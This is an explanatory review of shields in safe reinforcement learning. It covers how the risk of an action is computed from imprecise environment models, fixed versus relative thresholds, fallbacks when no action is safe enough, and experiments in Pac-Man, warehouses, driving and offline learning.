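# Safe reinforcement learning with imprecise environment models and a safest-action fallback

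## How a shield works and what it needs to know

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions by trying actions and receiving rewards. Safe reinforcement learning studies how to keep the agent from doing damage, both while it learns and afterwards. One method is a shield, which either gives the agent a set of allowed actions in each situation or replaces any action that isn't allowed. To determine which actions to allow, a shield needs a model of what each action can lead to in the environment, but in most applications nobody has an exact one. The two connected problems are then how to build a shield from an imprecise model and what the system should do when the shield finds no action safe enough. A common fallback is to take the safest action available, which may still be dangerous.

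### Learning by trial and error

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. For a delivery drone, the state could be its position, the actions the directions in which it can fly, and the reward a positive number on delivery with a small deduction for every step on the way. A rule that assigns an action to each state is a policy, and the agent's aim is the policy with the highest expected total reward. (Later rewards usually count for a little less than early ones.)

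The agent begins without any information about what its actions do, so it has to explore. A common method is to take a random action with some small probability and otherwise the action with the best record so far. This can cause harm because the agent learns that a manoeuvre crashes the drone only by trying it, and it needs several crashes to estimate how often that happens. In a simulator, the crashes only use computing time, but over a street they could injure people.

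Longer training does not reliably fix this. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained agents in a small grid world where slippery tiles lie next to lava. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for sliding into the lava, and on a slippery tile it had a 0.1 probability of slipping sideways. Without a shield, it learned to collect a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Agents with a shield fell in only a few times. The unshielded agent's objective allows occasional falls, because an agent that maximises expected reward will risk them if the safer route would reduce that reward more than the falls do.

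*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), sorts methods for preventing unsafe actions into three families. Designers can change the reward function so that unsafe actions reduce the agent's reward, add a separate cost function as a constraint, or block unsafe actions when the agent tries to choose them. Shields belong to the third family. Blocking prevents harm instead of penalizing it afterward, but it requires someone to work out in advance which actions are unsafe.

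### The risk of an action

The standard mathematical description of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

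A safety specification marks some of the states as unsafe, such as a collision. The risk of an action, r(s,a), is then the probability of reaching an unsafe state after taking action a in state s, if the safest choices follow. Shields usually compute it over a horizon, a fixed number h of future steps. Write v(s, h) for the lowest risk that any action offers in state s with h steps to go. It is 1 if s is unsafe, and 0 if s is safe and no steps remain. Then

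r(s, a) over h steps = the sum over all s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′, h − 1).

So the calculation runs backwards, from short horizons to long ones. Suppose a drone can be in open air, near a wall, or crashed, and can fly slowly or fast. If it flies slowly in open air, it stays there with probability 0.9 and ends up near the wall with probability 0.1. If it flies fast, each outcome has probability 0.5. If it flies slowly near the wall, it returns to open air with probability 0.9 and crashes with probability 0.1. If it flies fast there, it returns to open air with probability 0.6 and crashes with probability 0.4.

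| State and action | Risk over 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open air, slow | 0 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| Open air, fast | 0 | 0.050 | 0.055 |
| Near the wall, slow | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.109 |
| Near the wall, fast | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.406 |

With one step left, only a drone near the wall can crash, and its safest action there has a crash risk of 0.1. With two steps left, fast flight in open air has a 0.5 probability of ending near the wall, so its risk is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 if the drone then takes the safest action. With three steps left, the same action has a risk of 0.5 × 0.010 + 0.5 × 0.100 = 0.055. The rest of the column is calculated the same way.

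A shield compares these numbers with a threshold θ, the largest risk at which it still allows an action. With θ = 0.15 and a horizon of three steps, the drone may take any action in open air but must fly slowly near the wall. r(s,a) is the risk if the agent makes the safest choices from the next step on, so an agent that keeps taking riskier permitted actions faces a higher risk than r(s,a). The calculation also starts again in every state, so θ limits the risk at each decision, not the risk of the whole flight.

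The horizon has to be finite because a drone that flew forever would eventually drift into the wall, so every action in the table would have a risk of 1. A stricter threshold is not always better. In one experiment in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated drone delivered packages among buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind would push it off course, and the shield looked 20 steps ahead. A threshold of zero sent the drone the long way round a building and lowered its final reward. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, it flew between the buildings, a little further from the walls than an unshielded drone, and it learned faster and got more reward than with no shield or a threshold of zero.

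### The original shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed a shield built from a safety rule and an abstract model of the environment, neither of which includes probabilities. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". The model lists what the environment might do.

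The running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Each time the inlet valve opens or closes, it must stay in its new position for at least three seconds. The agent has to learn how to save energy because it isn't told how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The abstract model contains only the flows. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and not at all when it is closed, and it flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second.

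The method uses the rule and the model to build a game between the agent, which picks actions, and the environment, which may respond in any way the model permits. An algorithm solves the game by first marking the unsafe states as lost. It then marks every state from which the environment can force the system into a lost state whatever the agent does, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield allows exactly those actions that are certain to keep the system inside it. For the tank, the game has 602 states. The resulting shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres while nothing drains away. Every state in the winning region has at least one action that keeps the system inside the region, so this shield always leaves the agent an action to take.

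Alshiekh and colleagues described two places to put a shield. In the first, which later authors call pre-shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. In the second, post-shielding, the agent chooses freely and the shield replaces any unsafe action with a safe one. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one. The placement affects how well the agent learns but not the safety guarantee. In a simulated driving task, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the run.

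The shield has to stay on after training. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. In most of the experiments, policies learned with a shield behaved less safely than those learned without one. An agent that never makes a fatal move has little chance to learn that the move is fatal, although the result also held when the shield penalized the agent for the moves it blocked.

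The shield works only if the model includes everything the real environment can do. The model may be coarse, and it may include things that never happen. But suppose the inlet actually delivers 3 litres per second. The shield lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres, three seconds bring in 9 litres, and the tank overflows. By design, the construction gives no protection in this case. If the environment does something the model excludes, the game counts as won, and the shield no longer has to block any action.

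A model that includes every possible outcome can leave no state from which safety is guaranteed. In the drone example, both actions near the wall might end in a crash, and both actions in open air might lead to the wall. The winning region is therefore empty, and the original method yields no shield. Using risks and thresholds avoids this problem, but someone then has to supply the probabilities of the outcomes instead of just listing them.

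### What can be unknown

Sometimes the designers know which outcomes are possible but not how likely each one is. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes a known map of which states can follow which, and estimates the transition probabilities by counting observed transitions. These estimates are rough when the counts are small. One remedy is an interval model, which gives each unknown probability a lower and an upper bound, but the shield's decision can then depend on whether it assumes the worst or the best case. If the risk of an action is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the shield blocks the action under the worst-case assumption and allows it under the best-case one.

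In other systems, the designers don't fully know the physics. They may have the right equations but not the right value for a number in them, such as the slope of a track, the strength of a brake or, in the tank example, the inflow. They may also lack the equations themselves. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) makes the shield's dependence on this knowledge explicit by defining a "compatible" environment as one that conforms to the assumptions in the shield's specification. The shield's safety guarantee doesn't cover any other environment.

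Part of the current state may also be hidden, as when a drone has no rear-facing sensor and another aircraft is behind it. A shield can then use a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states the system might be in, based on the sensor readings so far. Exact planning under these conditions is hard and in some cases mathematically impossible, so practical shields tend to block some actions that are in fact safe.

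Even a shield with a perfect model can fail if the system misreads the sensor information it receives. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) studies an aircraft that taxis by camera, with a neural network that estimates its position on the taxiway from each image. In the drone example, if the camera reading indicates open air when the drone is near the wall, the shield uses the wrong row of the table and allows fast flight at a supposed risk of 0.055, when the real risk is 0.406.

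### What an error does to the allowed actions

Errors in the probabilities can do as much damage. Suppose the drone's designers have to estimate the figures above from trials, with θ still at 0.15. They try fast flight near the wall five times and see no crash. With a true crash probability of 0.4, this happens about 8% of the time (0.6 to the fifth power). They then estimate the crash probability, and therefore the risk, as zero, so the shield allows an action whose true risk is 0.406. The error also affects the risk calculated for earlier actions, because any action that leads to the wall now looks harmless too.

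Suppose instead that they have the right figure for fast flight but test slow flight near the wall ten times and see three crashes. If the true crash probability is 0.1, about 7% of such samples contain three or more crashes. The estimated risk of flying fast in open air rises from 0.055 to 0.165, so the shield blocks this action even though its true risk is well below the threshold. Near the wall, the estimated risk is 0.321 for slow flight and 0.418 for fast flight. Both exceed the threshold, so the drone is in a stuck state, where the shield allows no action.

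Experiments show both kinds of failure. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) tested shields built from between 10 and 20,000 samples per action in each state, in environments that included a version of Pac-Man. Shields that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities often missed the required level of safety when samples were few or moderate in number, even while their agents earned high rewards. Shields built for the worst case met the required level whenever they could be built, but on a slippery Pac-Man board with too few samples, the bounds were so wide that no shield could satisfy the specification. Each safety figure comes from only 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the rates are rough, but their direction agrees with the arithmetic above.

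The drone can reach a stuck state even when the model is correct. With the correct probabilities and a stricter threshold of 0.05, the shield allows slow flight in open air. One time in ten, that flight ends near the wall, where even the safest action has a risk of 0.109. The shield then blocks every action, although the drone must still take one.

The fallback is what the system does at that point. Pranger and Könighofer's shield offers the action with the lowest estimated risk, or several if they tie. Brorholt and colleagues add a tolerance κ and allow every action whose estimated risk is at most κ above that of the safest one, which leaves the learner some choice. In the stuck state that the three unlucky crashes produced, a tolerance of 0.05 allows only slow flight. That is the correct action even though its estimated risk is three times too high, because the fallback depends on the order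 of the actions' risks, which the error has not changed. A tolerance of 0.1 would also allow fast flight, since the two estimates differ by only 0.097, while the true risks differ by almost 0.3. A worse estimate can reverse the order. If two out of four slow flights crash, the estimated risk is 0.52 for slow flight and 0.424 for fast flight, so fast flight is ranked safest even though it is nearly four times as dangerous.

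Scarbro and colleagues object to measuring actions against the safest one because even the safest action in a state may be entirely unsafe. They hold every action to the same fixed limit and accept that stuck states will occur. For a system that can abort or return to manual control, they consider a stuck state a reasonable point to end autonomous operation. Other designs switch to a fixed manoeuvre, such as braking or landing, or to a separate backup controller that engineers trust to keep the system safe. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), the robot first tries a braking manoeuvre that its designers have verified in advance, then backs up to the last state in which it had an admissible action, then searches again among more candidate actions, and finally calls for a human operator. The paper also recommends that developers publish how often a robot uses each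 of these responses alongside its collision rate, since a robot can avoid every collision by hardly ever moving.

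## Pac-Man and warehouse robots: judging actions against the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues introduced the first shields to work with probabilities in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020), after posting an early version in 2018. They wanted a shield for situations in which no action is certain to be safe. They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it, and on a warehouse where a forklift has to avoid other forklifts. In both cases the designers knew the layout but not how the ghosts or the other forklifts would move.

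In every state, their shield compares each action with the safest one available instead of using a fixed threshold θ. Other designs make this comparison only as a fallback.

### Learning how the ghosts move

The method starts with observation. Jansen and colleagues watch each ghost in several small mazes and count which way it goes at each position. To get by with fewer observations, they don't record exactly where Pac-Man is. They divide the maze, as seen from the ghost, into zones such as near or far and north or south, and they assume that the ghost behaves the same way wherever in a zone Pac-Man is. The estimated probability that the ghost takes a certain exit is then

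the number of times it took that exit with Pac-Man in the zone ÷ the number of times it took any exit from there with Pac-Man in the zone.

Suppose a ghost left a junction 50 times while Pac-Man was near and to the north, and went north 35 of those times. The model gives that move a probability of 0.7. Because the model uses Pac-Man's position relative to the ghost, it also applies to larger mazes in which nobody has watched the ghost.

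The counting stops when the researchers are confident that more data would change little. Another version of the paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2020), cites Hoeffding's inequality as a way to work out how many observations are enough. This standard result describes how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability.

### Risk over ten steps

Combining the ghost model with a particular maze gives a Markov decision process. Its states record where Pac-Man and the ghosts are and whose turn it is. They leave out the dots, which affect the reward but not whether a ghost catches Pac-Man. For the classic maze, this reduces the model from about 10^50 states to about 10^12.

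Storm, a model checker, then computes the risks. A model checker is a program that calculates whether, or how probably, a model satisfies a specification. For each position and move, Storm finds the lowest probability that a ghost catches Pac-Man within the next ten steps, which is r(s,a) with a horizon of ten.

Even 10^12 states are too many to handle at once, so for each decision the researchers build only the part of the model that the players can reach in ten steps, and they ignore ghosts too far away to matter. They also compute the risk from each ghost separately and combine the risks as if the captures were independent. Two ghosts with capture probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3 then give a combined risk of 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.44. The smallest maze took 5,912 runs of the model checker and about ten minutes on one processor, and the largest took 269,426 runs and five and a half hours.

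### The relative rule

The shield uses a strictness d between 0 and 1 (δ in the paper). It allows action a in state s if

d × r(s,a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s.

With d = 1 only the safest action remains, or several if they tie. With d = 0 the shield blocks nothing.

The safest action always passes this test, because multiplying its risk by a number no greater than 1 cannot increase it. Every state therefore keeps at least one allowed action. The risk r(s,a) is calculated assuming that the safest actions follow. Since the shield never blocks those actions, blocking others doesn't change any of the risks, and Jansen and colleagues can work out the allowed actions for each state separately.

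Suppose d = 0.9 and three moves have capture risks of 0.40, 0.44 and 0.50. Multiplying by d gives 0.36, 0.396 and 0.45. The shield allows the first two moves because their products are below 0.40, the lowest of the original risks, and it blocks the third. If one move instead had no risk and another had a risk of 0.001, the shield would block the second, because its product, 0.0009, is above zero. The shield can therefore allow four extra captures in a hundred when every move is dangerous, but it allows no extra risk when a perfectly safe move is available.

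The rule therefore allows more risk as the safest available action becomes more dangerous, and d determines how much more. Because no risk exceeds 1, the shield blocks nothing in any state where the lowest risk is d or more. For example, if d = 0.3 and Pac-Man's safest move fails 30% of the time, the shield allows him to walk straight into a ghost.

Jansen and colleagues chose a relative rule because in some states every action is dangerous but one is still clearly better than the rest. They also considered a fixed limit on risk, calculated as if the agent made the worst possible choices afterwards. This limit would hold whatever the agent did later, but it could restrict the agent too much and leave it with no allowed action in some states.

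Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, tested the rule on a slippery corridor, two drone-delivery maps and a power-management problem. In all of them the agent could avoid risk entirely, so the rule blocked every risky choice, however strict or lenient the setting. They also tested an additive version, which applies the tolerance κ in every state, not only in the fallback. It allows an action with a risk of 0.001 even when a zero-risk action is available, but Heck and colleagues found it hard to tune. In many tests it either blocked every risky action or had no effect. In the power-management problem, an agent that cared only about reward reached a bad state with probability 0.479 both with and without this shield, although the strictest limit tested was 0.01.

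Heck and colleagues conclude that neither version guarantees any particular level of safety. In one of their examples, the safest course has a total failure risk of 0.1, and the agent can twice take an extra 10% chance of failure. Taking the first gamble raises the total risk to 0.19. With d = 0.5, the shield allows this, and then allows the second gamble for the same reason, raising the total to 0.271. To limit the risk of a whole run, a shield must keep track of the risks already taken.

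### Weakening the shield when progress stops

A shield that blocks every slightly risky move can keep the agent from finishing its task. If the last dots lie beyond a ghost, Pac-Man may stay in a safe corner indefinitely. For such cases, Jansen and colleagues propose iterative weakening. When the agent stops making progress, the program lowers d slightly to allow more actions, then restores the old value once progress resumes. The risks are already in a lookup table, so this takes no new model checking, but someone has to decide beforehand what counts as progress.

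Lowering d weakens the restriction gradually only in states where every action has some risk. If any action has zero risk, all actions with positive risk stay blocked whether d is 0.9 or 0.1, because a positive risk multiplied by a positive number is still more than zero. Only d = 0 unblocks them, and it allows every action at once, including a move into a ghost.

In iterative weakening, stalled progress triggers the change. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead describes a shield that becomes stricter when the agent learns behaviour that takes it close to unsafe states, and more permissive as the agent becomes more skilled.

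### Results in the maze and the warehouse

The experiments used the relative rule with iterative weakening, though the paper doesn't report the value of d. Each agent trained for 300 games. Pac-Man earned 10 points for each dot and lost 1 for each step. It also earned 500 points for clearing the maze and lost 500 if a ghost caught it.

| Maze size | Ghosts | Win rate, no shield | Win rate, shield | Average score, no shield | Average score, shield |
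|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.84 | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.40 | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.07 | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −129 | 340 |

With one ghost, the shielded agent usually won, while the unshielded agent almost always lost. With three ghosts, the shielded agent still lost 93% of its games, and with four it won practically none. The shield still improved the score in the largest maze by delaying capture. Nearly every game there ended with the 500-point penalty, so the shielded agent must have gained about 840 points before capture, compared with about 370 for the unshielded one.

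Maze size and the number of ghosts increase together, so the table cannot separate their effects. The unshielded agent was also a weak baseline. It chose its moves based on the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away. The shield gave this short-sighted agent a ten-step calculation, and a more capable learner would probably have gained less from it.

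In the warehouse, forklifts collect packages from shelves and take them to an exit, and some corridors are too narrow for two forklifts to pass each other. Crowding is worst near the exit, where every forklift has to go, so the researchers shielded only the crossings closest to it. The learning forklift received 20 points for loading a package and 20 for delivering it. The step penalty and the 500-point bonus and penalty were the same as in Pac-Man.

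| Crossings shielded | Success rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | −186 |
| 2 | 0.31 | −28 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 303 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 420 |

Shielding more than eight crossings made little further difference. This is useful for large systems, because most of the benefit came from a few crossings and the shield needs risk calculations only for those. But even with eight crossings shielded, nearly three runs in ten failed.

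### Ten steps ahead, from a single estimate

Jansen and colleagues attribute the poor results with three and four ghosts to the ten-step horizon. Ghosts can take more than ten steps to surround Pac-Man. While the trap is forming, every route may have a ten-step risk of zero, so the shield blocks none of them. By the time the risk appears in the calculation, every move may be dangerous, which is when the relative rule is most lenient.

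Computing the risk from each ghost separately may make this worse. If Pac-Man is in a corridor with a ghost approaching from each end, it could escape the left-hand ghost by running right and the right-hand ghost by running left. Both risks can therefore be low, and so can their combination, even though Pac-Man has no way out.

A longer horizon would help with traps, but the ghost model is an approximation, and its errors add up as the horizon grows. Könighofer and colleagues, who used the relative rule in their Snake experiments, recommend that the horizon at least exceed the number of steps between decisions. They warn that an agent can still end up where every action is dangerous.

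The other weakness is that the shield treats each estimated probability as exact, whereas an interval model would allow for error. The relative rule is especially sensitive to risks wrongly estimated as zero. Suppose a ghost turns back at a junction 5% of the time, killing Pac-Man if he is going left. In 30 observations, the researchers have about a 21% chance of never seeing the ghost turn back (0.95 to the 30th power). If they never see it, the model gives the move left a risk of zero. If the move right has a correctly estimated risk of 0.01, the shield blocks it and forces Pac-Man to go left, where the true risk is five times as high. A fixed threshold of 0.02 would have allowed both moves, and the agent could at least have learned from experience which was better.

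### A fixed limit for a left turn

Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, independently developed a similar shield, but with a fixed threshold. Their simulated car must turn left at an intersection without traffic lights while another car, a pedestrian or both may cross its path. At each step it can brake hard, brake moderately, keep its speed or accelerate. The specification requires the car to reach its goal without first colliding, and the shield allows an action only if the probability of meeting this requirement, given the safest choices afterwards, is above 0.9999. In the terms used here, θ is about 0.0001.

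This calculation has no finite horizon, which is practical for a left turn because the task ends once the car is through the intersection, so the long-run risk doesn't have to reach 1. To make the computation possible, the researchers divided positions into 2-metre steps and vehicle speeds into steps of 2 metres per second, and interpolated between these grid points. They suggest a stricter threshold to make up for the resulting error.

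A fixed threshold can leave no allowed action. The agent then takes the safest action by following the policy with the highest probability of meeting the specification. In the scenario with both a car and a pedestrian, however, the researchers computed a set of allowed actions for each road user and kept only the actions in both sets. The sets may not overlap, for example if the agent can avoid the car only by accelerating and the pedestrian only by braking. The agent then brakes hard, which the paper describes as always safe in this scenario.

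The shielded agent had no collisions during training or in 10,000 simulated runs of each scenario after it. With both a car and a pedestrian present, an unshielded agent collided in 0.96% of runs and an agent following hand-written driving rules in 3.62%. The shielded agent took 28 time steps on average, compared with 22 for the unshielded agent and 42 for the rule-following one. An agent that chose at random among the allowed actions needed 87 steps but also had no collisions, so the safety came from the shield and not from what the agent had learned. Penalties alone did not achieve the same result, since the unshielded car stayed where it was when the researchers raised the penalty for a collision to five times the reward for reaching the goal.

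Zero collisions in 10,000 runs is good evidence that the risk was low, but it can't confirm a collision rate as low as 0.0001. If that were the true rate, 10,000 runs would still have no collisions about 37% of the time. The shield's model also contained the behaviour rules that controlled the simulated traffic, so the test doesn't cover drivers who behave differently. Bouton and colleagues stress that the model has to be conservative for the result to hold on a real road.

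The threshold limits the risk at each decision, not over a whole run. The rule therefore cannot guarantee that the trained policy will meet the specification with the chosen probability, although they also write that this is guaranteed.

The two rules differ most in very safe and very dangerous states. The table shows both rules applied to three invented states, with a fixed threshold of 0.05 to keep the numbers readable.

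| Risks of the available actions | Relative rule, d = 0.9 | Fixed threshold 0.05, safest action as fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.001, 0.03 | allows 0 | allows all three |
| 0.02, 0.04, 0.10 | allows 0.02 | allows 0.02 and 0.04 |
| 0.40, 0.44, 0.50 | allows 0.40 and 0.44 | allows only 0.40, as the fallback |

The fixed threshold lets the agent learn where mistakes are unlikely to cause harm, and the fallback removes its choice of action where harm is likely. Könighofer and colleagues describe this combination as an alternative to the relative rule they used for Snake. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which four of the Pac-Man paper's five authors wrote with Stefan Pranger in 2025, defines a safe action by a fixed limit. If no action in a state meets that limit, the article suggests using either the safest action or a fixed manoeuvre.

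## Learning from a fixed dataset

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) allows for the estimation errors that the Pac-Man shield ignores. It replaces each estimated probability with an interval and calculates risk from the worst probabilities the intervals permit. The method is for offline reinforcement learning, where the program can't try actions out and must learn from a fixed dataset, recorded while an earlier policy, the baseline policy, was in control. Offline learning is useful where experiments would be dangerous or expensive, as in healthcare.

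Learning from a fixed dataset causes no accidents, because the program takes no actions while learning. Once in use, however, the finished policy may cause accidents by choosing actions that looked good only because the dataset had few examples of them. The shield therefore limits which actions the program may include in the policy.

### From counts to intervals

For each state s and action a, let N be the number of times the baseline policy took a in s, and k the number of times this led to a particular next state. The simplest estimate of that transition's probability is k ÷ N. Although the samples come from continuous recordings, Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) explain in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* that the samples still count as independent trials, because the next state depends only on the current state and action.

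Hoeffding's inequality then gives the margin of error, or radius:

radius = √(ln(2/δ) ÷ (2N)).

Here the interval runs from the estimate minus the radius to the estimate plus the radius, and δ is the accepted probability that the true value lies outside it. Galesloot and colleagues cap the interval at 1 and keep its lower end at or above a tiny positive number, so that a transition they know to be possible can't disappear from the model.

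Suppose a drone slips in 5% of the recorded cases, every slip is a crash, and δ is 0.001.

| Samples | Radius | Upper bound on the slip rate | With θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.195 | 0.245 | blocked |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.112 | blocked |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.07 | allowed |

The observed slip rate is the same in each row, so only the amount of data changes the decision. The upper bound falls to 0.1 at about 1,500 samples. Halving the radius takes four times as many samples. For an action that the baseline policy never tried, the interval covers nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

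A model has many intervals, and a single wrong one can make the shield allow a dangerous action. By the union bound, the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities. With 100 transitions and δ = 0.001 for each, all the intervals are therefore correct with a probability of at least 0.9. Galesloot and colleagues start with a total error probability of 0.1 and divide it equally among the transitions. More transitions mean a smaller δ for each, but the intervals widen slowly because δ appears inside a logarithm. Going from 100 transitions to 10 million lowers δ from 0.001 to 0.00000001 and raises the radius at 100 samples only from 0.195 to 0.309.

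Their implementation adds a constant to each count before dividing, so the estimate differs slightly from k ÷ N and small samples are pulled towards equal probabilities. If the constant is 4 and there are two possible outcomes, 5 slips in 100 become 9 in 108, or 8.3%. Strictly, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed frequency, not to this adjusted figure. The adjustment overstates the risk when the dangerous outcome is the rarer of the two and understates it when it is the more common one. Its effect shrinks as data accumulate, and Hoeffding's intervals are probably wide enough to make up for it.

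Hoeffding's intervals are certainly wider than necessary. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use for their shields, is computed directly from the probability of each possible count. For 5 slips in 100, its upper bound is about 0.16, compared with 0.245 for Hoeffding's. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper–Pearson interval always lies inside Hoeffding's. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) found that better statistical methods, together with knowledge of the model's structure, could reduce the number of samples needed by up to a factor of 100. Galesloot and colleagues kept Hoeffding's inequality because it is simple, so their shield blocks some actions that the same data could have justified.

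### The worst case

The safety specification requires the agent to reach a target state without first entering an unsafe one, with no fixed horizon. An agent that avoids unsafe states but never reaches a target state also violates it, so risk here means the probability of either failure.

Write v(s) for the lowest worst-case risk that any action offers in state s. It is 0 in a target state and 1 in an unsafe state. In every other state,

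r(s,a) = the largest possible sum over all s′ of P(s′ | s,a) × v(s′),

v(s) = the smallest r(s,a) of any action a.

The largest sum is taken over all sets of probabilities that lie within the intervals and add up to 1. The paper states the same recursion in terms of the probability of success, which is one minus the risk. Model checkers such as Storm can solve it by repeating the calculation until the values settle.

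*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes a quick way to find the worst-case probabilities. The method gives each outcome its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous outcome first, moving to the next most dangerous when an outcome reaches its upper bound.

Suppose that, of 100 recorded flights from one position, 5 crashed, 15 ended near a wall and 80 ended in open air, and that the worst-case risks from those outcomes are 1, 0.1 and 0. With a radius of 0.195, the probability intervals are 0 to 0.245 for a crash, 0 to 0.345 for the wall and 0.605 to 0.995 for open air. The lower bounds add up to 0.605, and the worst case assigns 0.245 of the remaining 0.395 to the crash and 0.15 to the wall. The worst-case risk is therefore 0.245 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.26, compared with 0.065 if the observed frequencies were exact. With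 10,000 flights and the same frequencies, the worst-case risk would be 0.085.

Because the recursion uses the worst case at every step, its risk estimate becomes more conservative along a route. If the drone has to pass three places, each with an observed crash rate of 5%, the observed rates give a total risk of 14%. With 100 samples for each place, the worst-case figure is 57%. All three true rates are very unlikely to lie at their upper bounds, but the calculation has to allow for that possibility.

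### Theorem 1 and the states it leaves out

The shield allows an action if its worst-case risk is at most θ. By Theorem 1 of the paper, the actions the shield allows also have a true risk of at most θ, with a probability of at least 0.9 for the settings used. This holds because, with that probability, every true transition probability lies inside its interval. The real environment is then one of the models that the worst-case calculation covers, so the true risk cannot exceed the worst-case risk.

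The paper calls a policy "θ-safe" if it uses only allowed actions. As with the earlier shields, such a policy can still fail with a probability above θ if it keeps choosing the riskier of these actions.

The theorem also assumes that every state has at least one action with a worst-case risk of at most θ, which is hard to satisfy when data are scarce. If an action could lead directly to an unsafe state but never has, it needs about 95 samples in the state where it is taken to qualify under a threshold of 0.2, with δ = 0.001 for each transition. The researchers used this threshold for three of their four benchmarks. For Pac-Man they used 0.01, which would require about 38,000 samples.

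For states where no action qualifies, Galesloot and colleagues use a fallback with a tolerance κ. Brorholt and colleagues write the whole rule as one formula, which in terms of risk is:

allowed actions in s = all actions with r(s,a) ≤ θ, if there are any; otherwise, all actions with r(s,a) ≤ v(s) + κ.

The second line resembles the relative rule for Pac-Man, but with a difference instead of a ratio.

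Theorem 1 doesn't cover these states, because its assumption rules them out. Its proof still gives a weaker result, that an action allowed by the fallback has a true risk of at most v(s) + κ if all the intervals are correct. With v(s) = 0.6 and κ = 0.05, this limit is 0.65, which gives little assurance of safety. In the extreme case, the dataset has no examples of any action in a state, and each action could lead straight to an unsafe state. All the worst-case risks are then close to 1 and every action is within κ of the safest, so the shield blocks none of them.

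The fallback also favours actions that appear often in the data. Suppose one action crashed in 30% of 10,000 trials and another never crashed in 20 trials. The upper bounds on their crash rates are 0.32 and 0.44, so with κ = 0.05 the fallback allows only the first. Yet the second is probably safer, because an action with a 30% crash rate would have less than a 0.1% chance of completing 20 trials without a crash. In an offline setting, the program cannot collect the extra samples that would correct the ranking.

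Galesloot and colleagues don't report how often their shields used this fallback, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour in their experiments the theorem covers.

### Following the old policy where data are thin

The researchers combine the shield with safe policy improvement, a group of methods in which "safe" refers to reward rather than to avoiding unsafe states. These methods aim to find a new policy that, with high probability, earns at least as much reward as the baseline policy, apart from a small permitted loss.

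Their main example is SPIBB, which Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) introduced in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. If an action appears in the dataset no more than a set number of times for a given state, the new policy takes it in that state with the same probability as the baseline policy. It gives the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value.

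For example, a baseline policy might go left at a junction 50% of the time, straight on 30% and right 20%. If only the left turn has too few samples, the new policy still goes left half the time, and otherwise takes whichever of the other two directions looks better. This is reasonable if the baseline policy was safe, but if the left turn leads over a cliff, SPIBB's new policy still takes it half the time.

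Galesloot and colleagues therefore shield the baseline policy first. They set the probability of each blocked action to zero and divide its original probability equally among the allowed actions. If the shield blocks the left turn, the shielded baseline goes straight 55% of the time and turns right 45% of the time. SPIBB then improves on this policy. If both directions have enough samples, SPIBB always chooses the one with the higher estimated value. If going straight has too few samples, it keeps its 55% probability, whatever its estimated value.

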